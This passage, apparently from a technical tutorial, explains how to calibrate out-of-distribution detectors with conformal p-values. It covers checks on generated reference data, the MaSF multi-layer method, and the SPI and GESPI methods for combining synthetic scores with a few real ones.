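| Check the 50 highest (Label-Trim) | 1.0% | 1.52 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Check 50 at random and keep only those | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every OOD case (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.55 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting scores without checking them detects the most OOD images, but only because it also flags about three times as many ordinary images as intended. Using the small random sample detects none, since 50 clean images are too few to set a 1% threshold. Label-Trim takes the same human effort and comes close to the ideal.

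### Testing the reference itself

The held-out inputs can also show how a generated reference differs from real data. The simplest check is to compare the scores of real and generated cases, but errors that cancel each other out may not show up in a single score per case. Three other tests use more of the information in each case.

A developer can train a classifier on the detector's features to distinguish real from generated cases, then measure its accuracy on cases it hasn't seen. If the two distributions match, the accuracy should be about 50%. With 100 real and 100 generated test cases, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 65% would be a clear sign that the distributions differ, while 52% could easily be chance.

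A linear classifier can't detect that a reference has the right mean but too little spread, because no straight boundary separates two sets of points with the same center. Adding squared features helps. The test can also be too sensitive. If generated summaries always end with a full stop and human ones don't, the classifier may reach 100% accuracy using a feature that barely affects the OOD score.

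To check whether the generated reference has the right spread, the developer can find its main directions of variation, project the real cases onto them and compare the variances. With 200 real cases, each estimated variance has a relative standard error of about 10%. If the reference has only 80% of the correct variance in some direction, the ratio of real to generated variance there should be 1.25, which is 2.5 standard errors above 1. An excess of that size isn't conclusive in one direction among hundreds, but it would be if it appeared in many of them.

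The developer should check the directions with little variation as well as the largest ones, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance and an error in either matters just as much. In high dimensions, the smallest variances are estimated too low even for a perfect generator, so the developer should project some generated cases that weren't used in the fit and compare the real ones with those. This test still compares only variances, so it can miss separate groups, as with the values near −1 and 1, whose mean and variance a single Gaussian matched.

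The developer has to count false alarms separately for each language, subject or type of user to find problems like the one affecting the helpline's dialect speakers. These counts are unreliable for small groups. If a group's true false-alarm rate is 15%, three times the target, a sample of 20 cases will still contain at most one false alarm about 18% of the time. The developer will also miss problems in any group that wasn't recorded in the data.

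A separate threshold for each group requires at least 19 inputs per group for a 5% target, and preferably many more. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) reports that detection with conformal p-values collapsed on two image datasets with only about 1,300 to 1,400 training images each, which left few calibration images per class, but worked well on a dataset with about 600 per class. The same network did much better on the two small datasets with an ordinary energy score, so the small calibration sets are a more likely cause of the collapse than poor features.

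Judging generated images by eye can be misleading. In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the image generator FLUX to make realistic-looking pictures of Siberian huskies. They calibrated a classifier on these pictures so that its list of possible labels should have included the right one for 95% of real huskies, but it did so for only about 60%.

None of these tests measures OOD detection. A detector that scored inputs at random would flag 5% of ordinary cases in every subgroup, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Even with a reference that matched real data perfectly, detection would fail if the features didn't distinguish cats from dogs. Measuring detection requires OOD examples, and the result applies only to OOD cases like them.

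### P-values from every layer

The examples so far use one score per case, but an anomaly in an image may appear in any layer or channel of a classifier. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, combine evidence across layers and channels while still controlling false alarms. Their detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), takes three steps for each class.

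1. *Score the channels.* It takes the maximum activation of each channel and compares it with the values for training images of that class. This gives a p-value that is small if the activation is unusually high or unusually low.
2. *Combine the channels in each layer.* It sorts the layer's $m$ p-values and uses the Simes statistic, the smallest value of $q_{(i)}\,m/i$, where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value. It then compares this statistic with those of the training images to get one p-value per layer.
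3. *Combine the layers.* It adds the logarithms of the layer p-values, as in Fisher's method, and compares the result with the results for held-out images of the class. This gives the final p-value.

Simes is better at finding one very strange channel, and Fisher's method is better at finding mild strangeness spread over many layers. For example, if four independent p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, Simes combines them into 0.004 and Fisher's method into 0.031. If all four are 0.1, Simes gives 0.1 and Fisher's method gives 0.018.

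Only the last step needs held-out images. The earlier p-values may be wrong because the channels and layers are far from independent and the network was trained on the training images. The last comparison corrects for this because held-out and new images go through the same calculation. A developer could therefore use generated images in the first two steps and real ones in the third, although Haroush and colleagues used real images throughout. In this design, the held-out images do need class labels.

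The guarantee depends on which question the test answers. To test whether an image belongs to any known class, the detector computes a p-value for every class and flags the image only if the largest is at or below the target. The false-alarm rate then stays within the target. Using only the predicted class is cheaper, but a wrong prediction leads to a comparison with the wrong class. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the bound becomes

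$$\alpha a + (1-a)$$

For a classifier with 95% accuracy and a 5% target, the bound is 9.75%.

Haroush and colleagues tested the predicted-class version on 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. The table shows the share of OOD images detected when the threshold flagged 5% of ID images.

| Method | Average | Lowest of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| Gram matrices | 94.9% | 80.4% |
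| Mahalanobis distance | 86.1% | 41.9% |

Using several layers mattered a great deal, since the best single-layer version detected only 64.7% on average. But these figures don't demonstrate the guarantee because, to match earlier papers, the benchmark used p-values all estimated from training images and a threshold set on ID test images. Haroush and colleagues report that detection changed little in a separate experiment with properly held-out images.

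They also explain that no method won every comparison because, without assumptions about the OOD data, no test can be the most powerful against every alternative. Knowledge of ordinary cases is enough to control false alarms, but choosing the best detector requires some idea of what OOD data might arrive.

### Adding generated scores to a few real ones

A developer with only 15 or 50 real inputs might also want to use generated ones to set the threshold. Pooling the two is risky because thousands of generated scores would outweigh the real ones. Two recent methods use the generated scores to adjust the threshold, but only within limits set by the real scores.

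*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, SPI, for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. SPI matches each rank among the real scores to a range of ranks among the synthetic ones. In its simplified form, it computes a threshold from the synthetic scores. If this threshold doesn't lie between two of the ordered real scores, SPI uses the nearer of the two instead.

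The main experiment used 15 real images, 1,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion and a 95% target. With these settings, the lower limit is the highest real score and there is no upper limit, so the threshold is either the synthetic threshold or the highest real score, whichever is higher. A new real score exceeds the highest of 15 others with probability 1/16, so the error rate is at most 6.25%, however bad the synthetic images are.

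With the 15 real images alone, the classifier had to return every label to guarantee 95% coverage, which is useless. With synthetic images alone, it missed that target for some classes. SPI stayed within its limits and returned smaller sets of labels. The same reasoning about ranks would apply to a single OOD threshold, but the experiments cover only prediction sets.

The other method, GESPI, comes from the paper with the husky images and does cover outlier detection. Its user chooses a target $\alpha$ and an extra tolerance $\varepsilon$. GESPI flags a case if either of these conditions holds:

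- The real scores alone justify flagging it at $\alpha$.
- The pooled real and synthetic scores justify flagging it at $\alpha$, and the real scores alone justify it at $\alpha+\varepsilon$.

With 199 real inputs, a target false-alarm rate of 5% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the threshold must lie between the 14th-highest and 10th-highest real scores. The pooled scores determine where in that range it falls. The average false-alarm rate can't exceed 7%, even if the synthetic data are worthless.

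The narrow reference from the previous section, with 80% of the correct variance in 1,024 dimensions, is an example of bad synthetic data. The 14th-highest and tenth-highest real scores would be about 1,364 and 1,374. Pooling all the real scores with 10,000 generated scores would give a threshold of about 1,110, which nearly every ordinary case exceeds. GESPI would instead use 1,364 and flag about 7% of ordinary cases, which is no better than setting a 7% threshold from the real scores alone.

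Good synthetic data make the false-alarm rate more predictable, most clearly in a simpler version of GESPI that uses only the second condition. If there were very many generated scores and they matched the real ones perfectly, this version's false-alarm rate would be almost exactly 5% for 87% of held-out sets and lower for the rest. With the 199 real scores alone, the rate would exceed 5% for nearly half of the sets. The full version flags at least as many cases as a test using only the real scores, so it keeps that test's detection power but also its excess false alarms.

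So far, the evidence for outlier detection comes from tests that used real data in place of generated data. Bashari, Lee and colleagues tested three tabular datasets, using 100 clean real cases and a larger real collection in which 5% were outliers. They deleted the 2.5% of this collection that looked most abnormal and treated the rest as synthetic. GESPI's error rate was close to the target and varied less than that of the real-only test at the higher tolerance. On a dataset of space shuttle measurements, its detection rate was close to that of an ideal test with all the outliers removed from the larger collection.

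That is easier than using a model's own samples, because most of the "synthetic" cases did come from the normal distribution. The paper suggests first testing whether the synthetic and real data give significantly different error rates, and using only the real data if they do. With few real cases, this test can easily miss a difference, so the limit of $\alpha+\varepsilon$ still matters.
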